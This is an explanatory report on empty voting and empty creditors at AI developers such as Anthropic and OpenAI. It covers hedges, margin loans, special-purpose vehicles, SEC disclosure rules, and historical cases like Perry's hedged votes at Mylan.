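The percentages overstate SoftBank's influence, however, because it had little freedom in the most important elections. Under the same agreement, it had promised to vote for the directors nominated by the Alibaba Partnership, as Alibaba explained when it listed in Hong Kong in 2019.

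The Alibaba contracts also show why the calculation has to cover a whole corporate group. Some of these contracts went through Gawain II, a wholly owned subsidiary that had its own forward contracts with the parent. When these internal contracts ended in 2024, SoftBank recorded a gain of ¥546.1 billion in the parent company's accounts but not in the group's accounts. Someone who looked at either company alone would have counted an internal contract as a hedge.

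The buyer in a forward sale can be the company whose shares are being sold. During a fight with an activist investor in 1994, the Union Bank of Switzerland reportedly agreed to buy two large shareholders' shares, with the purchase to take place soon after an important meeting. The sellers kept their votes for the meeting, and the bank expected at least one of them to vote its way. Hu and Black treat this as a way for managers to place votes with friendly holders who no longer bear the risk. A seller would lose the votes if the contract allowed the buyer to borrow the shares and the buyer did so before the vote.

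### Loans secured on shares

A shareholder can also raise cash through a margin loan while keeping its shares and usually its votes. The loan's effect on the shareholder's exposure depends on whether the lender has recourse, which is the right to claim the borrower's other assets if the shares don't cover the debt.

Suppose the investor borrows $16 billion against its $40 billion stake, and the developer then loses 70% of its value. The shares are now worth $12 billion. With recourse, the investor still has to repay the $16 billion, so the loan has not changed its exposure and it loses the full $28 billion. Without recourse, it can give the lender the shares and keep the $16 billion, which limits its loss to $24 billion and leaves the lender to bear any loss beyond that.

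A loan without recourse therefore contains something like a put option, with a floor at the size of the debt. In this example the floor is at 40% of the original share price, so it has little effect on the investor's exposure to ordinary price movements and limits its losses only if the shares fall by more than 60%. If the investor had borrowed $32 billion, it could not lose more than $8 billion. Lenders rarely lend that much against a single company's shares, partly because they would bear any further loss.

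Margin loans also require the borrower to add cash or repay part of the debt when the share price falls. A borrower that pays puts more of its own money at risk. If the loan is non-recourse, the borrower may instead let the lender take and sell the shares, losing the votes with them. But it would have kept its votes until then, including on any decision that led to the fall.

A loan contract can give the lender recourse to the borrower's other assets, but that right is worth very little if the borrower has few of them. Large investors often borrow through a subsidiary whose only asset is the shares. Unless the parent company has guaranteed the debt, the calculation should treat such a loan as non-recourse.

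### Special-purpose vehicles

Investors who could not buy shares in a private AI developer directly have often bought into a special-purpose vehicle that owned some. The investors bear most of the risk, but the vehicle is the shareholder, and its manager usually decides how to vote. The calculation therefore requires dividing the vehicle's exposure among the people who will gain or lose.

For example, an investment vehicle might hold $1 billion of a developer's shares and have a manager that put in 1% of the money, controls all the votes and receives a fifth of the other investors' profits. If the developer loses 70% of its value, the manager loses $7 million and the others lose $693 million. If the developer gains 50%, the manager makes $5 million on its own stake and another $99 million from its share of the others' profits. The manager bears 1% of the losses but receives about a fifth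 of the gains, so it has an incentive to favour risky decisions, even though it has no hedge and would truthfully deny having one.

An investor's exposure to a developer can pass through several layers of ownership. Before Anthropic listed, Cape Fear Advisors found that the investment fund Destiny Tech100 valued its exposure to the company at $134 million, about 18% of the fund. The fund held this exposure through a vehicle named Magnitude ANC III, and its filing described the asset as "economic exposure" to Anthropic's preferred shares. A shareholder whose shares represented $10,000 of the fund's assets therefore had about $1,800 exposed to Anthropic. The ordinary shareholders of such a fund don't vote at the developer, and the fund itself may not either. Finding out who does requires reading the vehicle's agreement.

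A fund and its vehicle may both report the same stake, so adding up published holdings can count one share twice. A vehicle may also own part of another vehicle, or a promise of shares, rather than the shares themselves. Its investors can then have exposure to the shares without a vote they could use anywhere in the chain.

### Unvested and locked-up shares

Employees often receive shares that vest over several years, and they lose any unvested shares if they leave. Hu and Black note that such shares usually carry votes from the start. An employee with 1,000 unvested shares and a 70% chance of staying until they vest has 1,000 votes but the exposure of roughly 700 shares. The employee may also have stock options, which add exposure without votes, so someone who looks like an empty voter judging by shares alone may not be one.

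In an extreme case from 1991, the computer company NCR set up an employee share plan with 8% of its votes while resisting a takeover by AT&T. Each employee got one vested share and 228 that would vest over 25 years. A court struck the plan down as an attempt to give votes to holders likely to side with management.

The chance of vesting also depends on the outcome. If an accident led a developer to dismiss a third of its staff, many employees would lose both their unvested shares and their salaries. The salary is a related interest, and for junior employees it may well be worth more than the shares. It could also make them more reluctant to support a long pause that threatened their jobs.

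A lock-up has a different effect, because the holder already owns the shares outright and bears the whole gain or loss. Locked-up shares therefore count in full, and the holder is more closely tied to the company than an investor who can sell at the first sign of trouble. This holds only if the agreement also forbids hedging, as lock-ups commonly do, and only until the lock-up ends. A shareholder whose lock-up expires in a month can approve a risky release today and sell before anything goes wrong.

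## Finding out whether a holder is hedged

A hedge is usually a private contract between a shareholder and a bank. The company does not sign it, and its records still show the same shareholder with the same number of shares. The 33 exhibits that Rijo reviewed are mostly Anthropic's own agreements, so they would not show that one of its investors had bought put options. An outsider has to look at the investors' own reports, most of which go to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator.

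### Reports by large shareholders

Anyone with the power to vote or sell more than 5% of a voting class of a listed company's shares must file a public report. An investor that may try to influence control of the company must file the longer version, Schedule 13D, within five business days of passing 5% and update it within two business days of a material change. Passive investors, many institutions and people who acquired all their shares before the company registered them can file the shorter Schedule 13G. The SEC's *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023) set the current deadlines.

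Only Schedule 13D requires filers to disclose hedges. Alston & Bird's *SEC Issues Final Rules to Modernize Ownership* (2023) explains that they must disclose derivatives that pay out only in cash, including total return swaps. A fund that swaps away the economic exposure of three-quarters of its stake therefore has to describe the swap if it files a 13D, but not if it files a 13G. Its 13G will show the same number of shares as before because it can still vote and sell them.

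The SEC had also proposed to treat some holders of cash-settled derivatives as owners of the underlying shares, but it issued guidance instead. According to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Adopts Significant Amendments to Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, the guidance uses three tests from an earlier SEC release on swaps. A derivative can make its holder an owner if it gives the holder power over the shares, if it is part of a plan to evade reporting, or if it includes a right to acquire the shares within 60 days. The 60-day limit does not apply to a holder that acquires the right to gain control, according to Vedder Price's *SEC Adopts Significant Amendments to Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*. These tests can expose hidden ownership, but they do little to expose an empty voter, who already counts as the owner of every share it can vote.

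At Anthropic, 5% of Class A was worth about $31 billion at the offer price, so a very large investor can stay below the reporting threshold. Amazon and Google probably don't have to report their Class N stakes, which The Tech Portal put at more than $100 billion each, because the rules generally cover only voting shares. A hedge on tens of billions of dollars of stock would probably be large enough to appear in the two companies' published accounts, though perhaps without the strike prices and dates needed to calculate its effect.

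Holders that acquired all their shares before registration have 45 days from the end of the quarter to file a 13G. Because the 45th day falls on a holiday weekend, the first deadline is 16 February 2027, nearly three months after Anthropic listed.

### Insiders and fund managers

Directors, senior executives and holders of more than 10% of a voting class generally report their trades within two business days. These reports cover derivatives, so a chief executive who put a collar on company shares would have to disclose it. The reports are the fastest and most detailed public information on hedging, but they cover very few people. In March 2026 a law extended the reporting duty to directors and officers of foreign companies listed in the United States, and JD Supra's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026) reports that the SEC planned rules to go with it.

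A listed company must also describe its policy on hedging by staff and directors in the proxy statement shareholders receive before they vote on directors. If it has no policy, it must say that it generally allows hedging. The rule doesn't require a ban, and it doesn't cover outside investors. The CHRO Association expected the SEC to propose simpler disclosure for the largest companies in autumn 2026, which could affect this requirement (*SEC's Proxy Overhaul Comes in Waves*, 2026).

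Managers of more than $100 million in listed US securities report their holdings every quarter on Form 13F. The form covers shares they own and options they have bought, but not short sales, swaps or options they have sold. An investor with a collar would therefore report the shares and the put but not the call.

Mutual funds publish their votes once a year on Form N-PX, along with the number of shares they had lent and did not recall in time to vote. The form does not identify who voted the lent shares. Hedge fund managers have to report only their votes on executive pay, so the form would not show how they voted on a merger or a director.

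Mutual funds also publish their full portfolios, including derivatives, on Form N-PORT. In February 2026 the SEC proposed returning to quarterly publication, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC proposes extended Form N-PORT deadlines and return to quarterly reporting* (2026). Less frequent publication would make it harder to tell what a fund held on the date of a vote.

### Short positions, share loans and swaps

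The SEC adopted a rule in 2023 that would make large investors report their short positions each month on Form SHO. A federal appeals court sent the rule back for more economic analysis without striking it down, and the SEC has postponed it several times. The first filings are now due on 14 February 2028, according to Morgan Lewis' *Short Sale Reporting on Form SHO* (2025). Even then, the public will see only combined figures, not individual investors' reports.

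A companion rule on share loans will require reports starting 28 September 2028 and public data starting 29 March 2029, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S. SEC Further Delays Compliance Dates* (2026). The data should make it easier to notice a rise in borrowing before a record date, but won't show which borrower voted.

The SEC's most useful proposal for finding hedged holders, made in December 2021, would have required anyone with a large position in swaps on a company's shares or debt to file a public report. According to AIMA, a trade body for hedge funds, the report would have included the holder's name, the swap position, any holding in the underlying shares or loans, and positions in related instruments. An outsider could have compared the investor's shares with its swaps in a single document.

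The SEC withdrew its proposed swap rule on 12 June 2025, along with 13 other proposals (Proskauer, *SEC Withdraws Fourteen Rule Proposals*). To adopt such a rule now, it would have to issue a new proposal (Morris, Manning & Martin, *Formal Withdrawal of SEC Rule Proposals*, 2025). Ten years earlier, Hu had described a "pressing need" for the SEC to do more about decoupling.

### What regulators can see

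Regulators have better information than the public. In the US, parties to a swap on a single company's shares must report the trade to a data repository, where the SEC can identify them. Brokers report customers' larger options positions to market regulators. Hedge fund advisers file confidential reports on Form PF, which regulators use in examinations and investigations. In April 2026 the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission proposed raising the filing threshold from $150 million in private fund assets to $1 billion (ThinkAdvisor, 2026).

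The SEC collects this information to police trading and financial risk, and it would need a separate investigation to link a hedge to a vote. Its records may also omit a swap between two foreign parties, and they would not show how much a holder stood to gain from a supply contract or a stake in a rival.

Hu and Hamermesh describe a "stunning" gap between the available data and what a court would need to judge a large institution's incentives, and argue that voluntary answers and subpoenas cannot fill it. Their argument is convincing for an asset manager with thousands of holdings, but less so for an investor with one large stake and a single swap on it. It is also convincing for a partner such as Amazon, because Amazon's cloud business is much harder to value than a swap.

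Under one proposal, courts would presume that shareholders are disinterested unless public information on their holdings suggests otherwise, and then allow a full review of holders large enough to matter. A developer's board could similarly check public filings for every holder, then closely question only those whose vote or consent could change a decision.

### What a private company's board can ask for

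Almost none of these duties apply to OpenAI's shareholders, because the large-holder, insider and proxy rules apply only if a company has registered its shares with the SEC. Microsoft, Nvidia and SoftBank still publish their own accounts, but a private fund may publish nothing.

A board can ask for more information by contract, most easily before it accepts the money. It could ask for a certificate of net exposure, which is a signed statement of the holder's shares, hedges and related interests across its corporate group. The certificate should show the holder's position on the date of a vote or consent, and its gain or loss under several outcomes, such as 10% and 70% falls in the developer's value. The agreement must also require the holder to report changes, or the holder could hedge the day after signing without telling the board.

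With notice of pledges, the board would know when an investor had used its shares as security for a loan. The notice should state the size of the loan, whether the lender has recourse, and when the lender could take the shares or their votes.

Audit rights would let the board check the investor's answers. If the investor has promised its bank confidentiality, an independent accountant could inspect the contracts and tell the company only the investor's net exposure. An audit may still miss a contract that the investor has hidden in an affiliate the audit doesn't cover.

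Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's unpublished investment agreements include any of these rights. Anthropic refuses to recognise share transfers that its board hasn't approved, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic backers offer up to $500 million in IPO shares*. That policy can stop an unapproved buyer from becoming a registered shareholder, but a cash-settled swap transfers no shares and needs no entry in the company's records.

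### What Anthropic's listing made possible

Holders could take positions against Anthropic before it listed. Traders already had perpetual futures, contracts that track a price and have no expiry date, and in early November 2026 the platform Hypercall announced options. The Block's *Hypercall to launch first Anthropic-linked pre-IPO options market* (2026) reported that these options would settle in cash, carry no votes and be unavailable to US customers. An investor who hedged with them would keep its votes. But Hypercall's options on all assets covered only $536 million of underlying value in September, far too little to hedge a stake worth billions.

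Options on Anthropic's shares began trading on exchanges on 23 November, two business days after the shares did. About 500,000 contracts changed hands by mid-afternoon, split evenly between calls and puts, according to CNA's *Anthropic options post solid debut, trailing SpaceX record*. A standard contract covers 100 shares, so the puts covered roughly 25 million shares, worth about $2.1 billion. An investor with a few hundred million dollars of stock could probably hedge it on the exchange over several days, but Amazon's holding of about 1.9 billion shares is too large to hedge this way.

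Protection is also expensive. Option prices implied moves of about 6% a day, or about 95% annual volatility. If that volatility lasted a year, a one-year put with a floor at 90% of the share price would cost about 30% of the shares' value under the Black-Scholes formula. At 40% volatility, it would cost about 11%. A large holder would therefore have a strong reason to use a swap or a collar, in which selling a call pays for some or all of the put.

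The listing also made short sales and bank swaps practical, but both depend on how many shares can be borrowed. A bank that takes on an investor's risk through a swap usually protects itself by selling borrowed shares short. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reported that only about 6% of the company is available for public trading. At $85.68 a share, a bank hedging a $30 billion swap would need to sell about 350 million shares, more than a third of the 980 million sold in the offering. It could borrow the investor's own shares instead, but the investor would normally lose the votes on those shares during the loan.

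This supply will grow. Up to 303 million more shares could become available in December 2026, and most holders' lock-ups last at most 180 days. The co-founders and holders of more than 0.5% face lock-ups of up to 365 days. If those lock-ups also forbid hedging, the largest holders will have little chance to hedge until late 2027.

OpenAI's investors have fewer ways to hedge because a bank cannot sell OpenAI shares short on an exchange. They can negotiate a forward sale, a non-recourse loan or a sale of exposure through a special-purpose vehicle. They can also bet against listed companies that depend on OpenAI, or buy credit default swaps on AI borrowers, but these hedges may fail if OpenAI's problems don't spread to those companies.

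### Reported cases

News coverage of SoftBank's OpenAI financing and of Anthropic's shareholders has not identified any investor that holds governance rights and has hedged its stake. This is weak evidence that no such investor exists, because the coverage is far from a complete search and most private hedges would not appear in filings.

SoftBank came closest when it sought a $10 billion loan for which the lenders could claim only its pledged OpenAI shares, according to the German news report *SoftBank-Aktie fester*, which cites Reuters. That would have limited SoftBank's loss if the shares collapsed. The lenders objected, partly because unlisted shares are hard to value and sell, and SoftBank at one point cut the target to about $6 billion. It later reopened talks for the full amount by offering a corporate guarantee (Stanciuc, 2026, *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new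 sweetener for lenders*).

SoftBank signed the two-year loan in August 2026 and guaranteed it, according to Mint's *SoftBank secures $10 billion margin loan backed by OpenAI stake*. The guarantee, which the lenders demanded, keeps the loan from working as a hedge, because SoftBank still bears the losses on its OpenAI shares for as long as it can pay its debts. Outsiders know the terms because SoftBank described the loan in its financial report.

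Some Anthropic investors have reduced their risk by other means. Business Standard reported that a broker was offering up to $500 million of shares on behalf of investors who expected large allocations in the IPO. Another seller was offering more than $1 billion of existing stock through a special-purpose vehicle. Business Standard did not name the sellers or say who would vote the shares, so neither case shows that anyone kept votes after passing on the risk.

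### Warning signs

Each of these signs justifies asking the holder for its contracts, but none is enough to show that it is an empty voter.

- A holder pledges its shares for a loan. If the lender has recourse, as SoftBank's lenders do, the holder still bears the full loss.
- A Schedule 13D mentions a swap. The swap may add to the holder's exposure instead of reducing it, or may end before the vote.
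- A manager reports put options on Form 13F. It may have bought them for a different client from the one that owns the shares.
- Trading in puts rises before an important decision. Many buyers of puts own no shares and have no votes.
- Share lending rises just before a record date. Short sellers borrow shares to deliver to buyers, and those buyers get the votes.
- A holder receives cash for shares that still appear in its name. It may have signed a forward contract that leaves it with much of the risk.
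- A special-purpose vehicle sells "exposure" to a developer. Its agreement may let the investors decide how the manager votes.
- An investor owns a large stake in a rival. A serious accident could reduce the value of both companies.
- An investor refuses to sign a certificate of net exposure. It may be protecting a trading strategy or keeping a promise to its bank.

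## Testing shareholders: when votes are cast without the risk

A hedged shareholder matters only if its votes could change a result. A test therefore has to consider both the shareholder's net exposure and the particular vote, since a holder with 4% of the votes may decide one election but not another.

### Three ways to get votes without the risk

The quickest way to get votes without the risk is to borrow shares over the record date. *Vote Trading and Information Aggregation* (Christoffersen, Geczy and colleagues, 2007) describes the usual terms. The borrower gives the lender cash, generally 102% of the shares' value, and the lender pays back most of the interest it earns on that cash. In the American companies studied, the median gap between the record date and the meeting was 54 days.

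Some shareholders become empty voters by accident because of the gap between the record date and the meeting. Anyone who sells the day after the record date can still vote at a meeting almost eight weeks later. British companies allow a gap of no more than 48 hours, but investors there can still borrow shares to vote them. Before one annual meeting, the property company British Land accused a dissident shareholder, Laxey Partners, of having borrowed 90% of the shares it was about to vote. Britain has no rule limiting the purposes for which shares can be borrowed. American rules let many traders borrow shares only for certain purposes, such as delivering shares they have sold short, but exempt large brokers.

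An investor can also buy shares and hedge them with a total return swap. This suits a long dispute because the investor keeps its votes for as long as it holds both positions and doesn't need to know the record date in advance.

An investor can also hold hedged shares in a company making a takeover bid and vote them to raise the value of its stake in the target. Stark was in this position at M-Flex, and the hedge fund manager Perry had used the same combination two years earlier.

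### Perry and Mylan

In July 2004 the American drugmaker Mylan agreed to buy King Pharmaceuticals for 0.9 of a Mylan share per King share, a 61% premium. Shareholders of both companies had to approve the deal. The details of Perry Corp's trades come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Perry Corp* (2009), a settlement in which Perry neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Perry already owned about 4.3 million King shares, on which it had a paper loss of $20.4 million. After the announcement, it sold Mylan shares short against them. If the merger closed, its King shares would become Mylan shares. Perry could then use those to close the short sales and keep the difference between the two prices. That difference existed because investors thought the merger might fail.

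In September an activist investor, whom Creswell (2005) identifies as Carl Icahn, disclosed that he owned 6.8% of Mylan and would fight the merger. The price difference widened from $3.26 to $5.19 a share in ten days. Perry would lose its expected profit if Icahn stopped the merger, but it could make even more if it added to its trades at the wider difference and he failed.

Perry therefore set out to offset his votes:

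1. Two banks borrowed 21 million Mylan shares from other investors and sold them short to Perry. They traded abroad or after hours, so the sales did not appear in public trading reports.
2. Perry signed swaps with the banks on the same shares. If the price fell, the banks would pay Perry for its loss. If the price rose, Perry would pay the banks for their loss on the short sales.
3. Perry bought another 5.6 million shares in ordinary trading, matching Mylan shares it had already sold short. A trader would usually use such purchases to close the short sales, but Perry left both positions open and kept the votes.

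Perry could vote 26.6 million shares, or 9.89% of Mylan, but had no exposure to Mylan's share price through them. The investors who had lent shares to the banks still bore the risk on them but could no longer vote them.

After interest, the votes cost Perry $5.76 million, or about 22 cents each on shares worth about $18.50. Perry also kept buying King shares and shorting Mylan. If the merger had closed on 11 November, Perry's $20.4 million paper loss would have become a $21.3 million profit. If the merger had cut Mylan's share price by 5%, an unhedged owner of the same Mylan shares would have lost about $25 million. Perry was hedged against that loss, so it had no such reason to care whether Mylan was overpaying.

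Secrecy increased Perry's profit, because news of a large block of votes in favour would have narrowed the price difference before Perry finished trading. Perry had to report its stake by 3 October but did so only on 29 November. It had relied on an exemption for institutions that buy shares in the ordinary course of business. The SEC concluded that buying shares to swing a merger vote could not qualify. It fined Perry $150,000 for the late report but did not challenge its right to vote.

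The merger never came to a shareholder vote, because King announced that it would have to restate its accounts and the companies called off the deal in February 2005. Icahn had sued Perry for $1 billion, but he dropped the case after the merger was called off, according to FDAnews' *Icahn Reiterates $20-Per-Share Offer for Mylan* (2005), so no court ruled on the strategy.

### TELUS and Mason

Mason Capital's bet on the price difference between TELUS's voting and non-voting shares involved only one company. Tingle (2012) reports in *Empty Voting* that Black put Mason's net stake at 5.5% of the company, far more than its holdings minus its short sales.

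TELUS withdrew its first plan to merge the two classes in May 2012 after Mason campaigned against it. Mason then asked for a shareholder meeting to add a supermajority requirement to the company's articles, according to the legal publication Lexpert. In October, 62.9% of the voting shares backed a new plan, which took effect in February 2013. A two-thirds requirement would have defeated it. Mason held under a fifth of the voting shares, so it would have needed far fewer allies to block a two-thirds vote than a simple majority vote.

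Tingle doubts that this was empty voting, since Mason, like any other owner of voting shares, wanted good terms for giving up the shares' special status. Mason also pointed out that TELUS's managers mostly owned non-voting shares and so stood to gain from the plan. A hedged investor can raise a valid objection that unhedged shareholders have missed, even when its vote is poor evidence of what is good for the company.

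### What share-lending data show

Christoffersen and colleagues looked for vote trading in ordinary share loans. Most investors who borrow shares do so to sell them short, which they have no special reason to do on a record date. The researchers therefore compared lending on record dates with lending on the surrounding days and treated the difference as borrowing for votes. Their American data covered the prices and quantities of loans from one large custodian bank. Their British data covered only quantities, but included the whole market for loans of shares in the FTSE 350, an index of 350 large companies.

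Share lending jumped on record dates, but the price of borrowing did not rise, so borrowers paid nothing extra for the average vote. Borrowing for votes was more common at companies performing badly, especially when the vote was close. It was also more common where shares had a wide gap between buying and selling prices, which the researchers took as a sign that some investors knew much more than others.

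They concluded that owners who don't know how to vote let their votes pass to investors who do. One British result supports this. Fewer votes changed hands when investors were warned that a proposal broke governance standards, presumably because owners then knew how to vote.

A single vote is worth little to an owner who expects the same result without it, so a borrower with a conflict of interest could also collect votes for nothing. The zero price therefore does not show that the borrowers were benign. The researchers could not see how anyone voted the borrowed shares. They found that more vote trading was associated with more support for shareholders' proposals and less for management's, but this pattern is consistent with borrowing either by informed investors or by investors who wanted to hurt the company.

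Later work suggests that votes are less free than this average implies. Aggarwal, Saffi and Sturgess also studied share lending and concluded that institutions value their votes and use them to influence companies. If so, owners probably give away the votes they care about least, and an investor trying to borrow votes for an important contest would find fewer on offer.

In *The Distribution of Voting Rights to Shareholders*, Fos and Holderness studied share trading instead of lending. They found that prices fall and trading surges once new buyers no longer get the vote, and suggest that activists had been buying shares for their votes. They also found that 91% of the time, companies reveal record dates only after they have passed, while the New York Stock Exchange sells the dates in advance to selected investors. Borrowing shares for one night is therefore easier for an investor who pays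 for this information than for one who relies on public announcements.

The counts in close votes may also be less exact than they look. Brokers sometimes lend out a client's shares and let the client vote anyway. A vote-counting firm checked 341 shareholder votes and found attempts to cast too many ballots in every one. Share lending was among the main causes.

### When empty voting could help

Decoupling turns the usual case for shareholder voting "on its head", as Barry, Hatfield and Kominers (2012) write in *A Theory of Empty Voting and Hidden Ownership*, which introduces their formal model of derivatives and shareholder voting. But an investor with a small stake and inside knowledge of an industry may vote better than thousands of owners who bear the full risk of their shares but have not read the proposal.

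Brav and Mathews (2011), in *Empty voting and the efficiency of corporate governance*, model an informed trader, such as a hedge fund, that can hold different numbers of shares and votes by borrowing shares, hedging, or trading between the record date and the meeting. Sometimes the trader ends up net short and votes to lower the company's value. Its presence can still improve decisions overall, and is likely to when other shareholders' votes are only weakly related to the right choice.

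A simplified calculation shows why their accuracy matters so much. Suppose the other shareholders choose the option that raises the company's value with probability *q*. The trader decides a fraction *d* of votes, chosen without regard to whether the others were right, and backs the better option with probability *p*. The chance of a good result is then

(1 − *d*) × *q* + *d* × *p*

which is higher than *q* only if *p* is greater than *q*. If the trader decides a fifth of votes and is right 70% of the time, it raises the success rate from 55% to 58% when the others are little better than a coin toss. It lowers the rate from 90% to 86% when they are usually right.

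This calculation treats every mistake as equally serious, which makes the trader's voting look better than it is. A net short investor profits most from the votes that lower the share price most, so its bad votes may destroy more value than its good votes add. "Better" here also refers only to the company's value.

Lee (2007), in *Empty Voting*, argues that commentators have exaggerated the danger, because existing law already covers many of the worst cases and private institutions have good reasons to deal with the rest. His argument is weakest where a small stake can decide the result alone. His examples are a minority shareholder with a veto and a deal that needs approval from a majority of the minority shareholders, as at M-Flex.

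### Large asset managers

Hu and Hamermesh list the rise of index funds as one reason ordinary asset managers now vote with weak or mixed incentives. An index fund buys every company in an index, so it may own the same percentage of both companies in a merger. If the buyer overpays by $1 billion in cash, the fund loses on its shares in the buyer roughly what it gains on its shares in the target.

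How an institution decides to vote can matter as much as what it owns. Hu and Hamermesh call this its "organizational voting dynamics" and include cases where a manager's environmental or social policy leads it to vote for something that lowers a company's value. *Mass Corporate Governance* (2026) makes the related complaint that the investors with the most power often have little incentive to use it, but regulators require them to vote anyway.

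These are mainly arguments about incentives, and they do not establish how often institutions vote badly. An index fund with shares in an AI developer still loses money if those shares fall, unlike Perry with its Mylan shares. Deciding whom to exclude is difficult in practice. Hu and Hamermesh warn that if courts disregard the votes of every institution with mixed interests, they will give more power to individual investors, who are often poorly informed, and to activists with their own agendas.

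### What an empty voter could win at Anthropic

An empty voter can win very little at Anthropic while the founders agree, because Founder LLC and the founders' personal shares together could carry about 61% of the general vote. A stake the size of Perry's 9.89%, if held entirely in Class A shares, would carry less than 5% of the general vote and no vote on most board seats.

That changes if the founders deadlock and leave the result to the Class A holders. If those holders would have split 52% to 48%, an investor could reverse the result by borrowing just under 4% of Class A shares, drawn proportionally from both sides, and voting them with the minority. That is about 290 million shares, worth $24 billion at the offer price.

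At Perry's cost per dollar of stock, those votes would cost about $280 million. An investor who also held a net short position equal to 1% of the company would recover that if the share price fell by 2.6%. The cost would not rule out an attempt, but the shares would be hard to find until more lock-ups end, because 290 million is nearly a third of the number sold in the offering. An investor would also need to predict the deadlock before the record date.

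Class A holders would also vote separately on any Anthropic proposal to weaken the rights of their shares. The founders own up to 23% of that class, so outside holders could outvote them. Like TELUS, Anthropic has voting and non-voting shares, but Mason's trade would be hard to copy at Anthropic because only Class A is listed and an investor could not easily sell Class N short.

A deal between Anthropic and its founders could give outsiders still more influence. Companies often ask the other shareholders to approve such deals, because Delaware courts give weight to a vote by people with no personal interest in the result. An empty voter could plausibly tip a close vote of this kind but not dominate it. With the founders' shares excluded, it could reverse a 52–48 split with about 220 million shares, but to match Stark's 48% of the minority it would need about 2.8 billion, worth around $230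 billion.

The most valuable vote to influence would be one on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, because the trust chooses most of Anthropic's board. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that the charter in force before the listing let stockholders change the trust's powers if enough of them voted to. The listing changed the share classes, so the old threshold is only a guide to what to look for in the current charter. A high threshold makes it harder for empty voters to help weaken the trust, but easier for them to block changes that would strengthen it.

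These votes could affect a pause or a release only by changing the board, the trust or the company's ownership, which would take months.

Shareholders can also use their position to get information. Lee recounts that in 2005 a Delaware court allowed a net short shareholder to seek company records, reasoning that the law already requires a proper purpose for inspecting them. An investor who gained access to an AI developer's board papers about a delayed release could learn a good deal without winning a vote.

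### OpenAI and SpaceX

The methods that Perry and Laxey used do not work at OpenAI, because there is no public market in which to borrow its shares. Collecting votes would also not give an investor control of the board, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors. Delaware law may still give a class of OpenAI shares a separate vote on changes that would harm that class, and a large investor could hold enough of one class to block those changes.

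Private consents are a bigger concern. If an investment agreement requires one investor's permission for a merger or a new share issue, that investor can block it alone. Microsoft had this power over OpenAI's restructuring, and there is no evidence that it had hedged its stake. But an investor in the same position that had sold most of its risk through a private forward contract would lose little from a long delay, so it could demand a higher price for its consent.

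If a safety pause in training reduced OpenAI's revenue and it had to issue new shares, a hedged investor with such a consent right could refuse permission until OpenAI resumed training or offered better terms. Outsiders can't tell whether any investor has this right.

Investors can borrow and hedge SpaceX's listed shares, but because Musk controls the company, an empty voter has little to gain in an ordinary election.

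| Decision | Who normally decides | What an empty voter would need | Possible effect on safety decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, general vote with the founders united | Founder LLC | No realistic stake is enough | None |
| Anthropic, general vote with the founders deadlocked | Class A holders | About 290 million shares to reverse a 52–48 split | Indirect, through a minority of directors |
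| Anthropic, change to Class A rights | Class A holders | About the same, in a similarly close vote | Usually none |
| Anthropic, founder deal put to other holders | Other Class A holders | About 220 million shares to reverse a 52–48 split | Depends on the deal |
| OpenAI, choice of directors | OpenAI Foundation | Investors have no vote | None |
| OpenAI, merger or share issue that needs an investor's consent | The investor with that right, if there is one | One contract | Could delay funding during a pause |
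| SpaceX, general vote | Musk | No realistic stake is enough | None |

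## Testing lenders: insured creditors and loans secured on AI shares

A lender's power matters most when the borrower needs extra time to pay or a waiver of a broken covenant. A long pause in training could put an AI developer in that position, because its revenue might fall while its rent and interest stayed the same. An empty creditor, whose loan is insured, might then refuse to help.

Testing a lender requires knowing what the borrower would need from it, how much the lender would receive after a default, including insurance payouts, and whether it can block a deal alone. When a group of banks makes a loan together, a majority can usually waive a covenant, but each bank normally has to agree to any delay in payments owed to it. Holders of 25% of a bond issue can usually declare a default.

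### A debt negotiation in numbers

Bolton and Oehmke (2010), in *Credit Default Swaps and the Empty Creditor Problem*, modelled how insurance affects a loan, both when it is made and when the borrower stops paying. In their model, a company may miss a payment because it lacks the cash, or because it has the cash but its owners hope the lender will settle for less. The lender can't prove in court which reason applies. It can renegotiate the loan or force the company into bankruptcy, and its credit default swap pays only if renegotiation fails. The standard swap contract has worked in much the same way since 2009, when an agreed restructuring stopped counting as a default.

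Suppose a company owes 100. It is worth 80 if it continues and 50 if the lender liquidates it. An uninsured lender can get 50 by liquidating, so continuing the business creates an extra 30 to share. If the company and the lender have equal bargaining power, they split the 30 equally and the lender accepts 65.

Now suppose the lender has bought a swap that brings its total up to 100 after a default. Liquidation gives it 50 and the swap seller pays the other 50. The company can't offer more than the 80 it is worth, so the lender refuses every offer and liquidation destroys 30 of value. Compared with the uninsured case, the lender is 35 better off before the cost of the swap, the shareholders are 15 worse off, and the seller is 50 worse off.

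A smaller swap makes the lender bargain harder, but the company survives and the swap pays nothing. If the swap brings the lender's total up to 75, the two sides have only 5 left to split, and the lender settles for 77.5.

| Lender's total after a default | Settlement | Left for shareholders | Value lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 (no insurance) | 65 | 15 | 0 |
| 75 | 77.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
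| 100 | None | 0 | 30 |

The lender refuses every offer once

liquidation value + swap payout > value of the company if it continues

which in this example means any swap that pays more than 30.

Moderate insurance can help borrowers as well as lenders. If the owners have the full 100 and pretend not to, they save 35 against an uninsured lender but only 22.5 against one insured up to 75. A lender that expects less of this pretence will lend more, or on better terms, and some worthwhile projects will get money they otherwise would not. Bolton and Oehmke make this point against earlier legal writing on empty creditors, including Hu and Black's, which focused on the harm after a borrower gets into trouble.

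The swap seller would lose less by adding 20 to the company's 80, so that the lender gets its 100, than by paying out 50 on the swap. But the seller is normally absent from the talks, and it may not know which lenders hold its swaps or may learn of the talks too late.

### Why lenders buy too much insurance

The fully insured lender's gain of 35 leaves out the price of the swap. If the seller charges a fair price, the premium equals the payout it expects, and the lender in the example above would do better to stop at 80. Bolton and Oehmke still find that lenders generally over-insure, even when sellers correctly predict how insured lenders will behave. The reason is easier to see if the lender buys the swap without knowing how much the company will be worth when the company stops paying.

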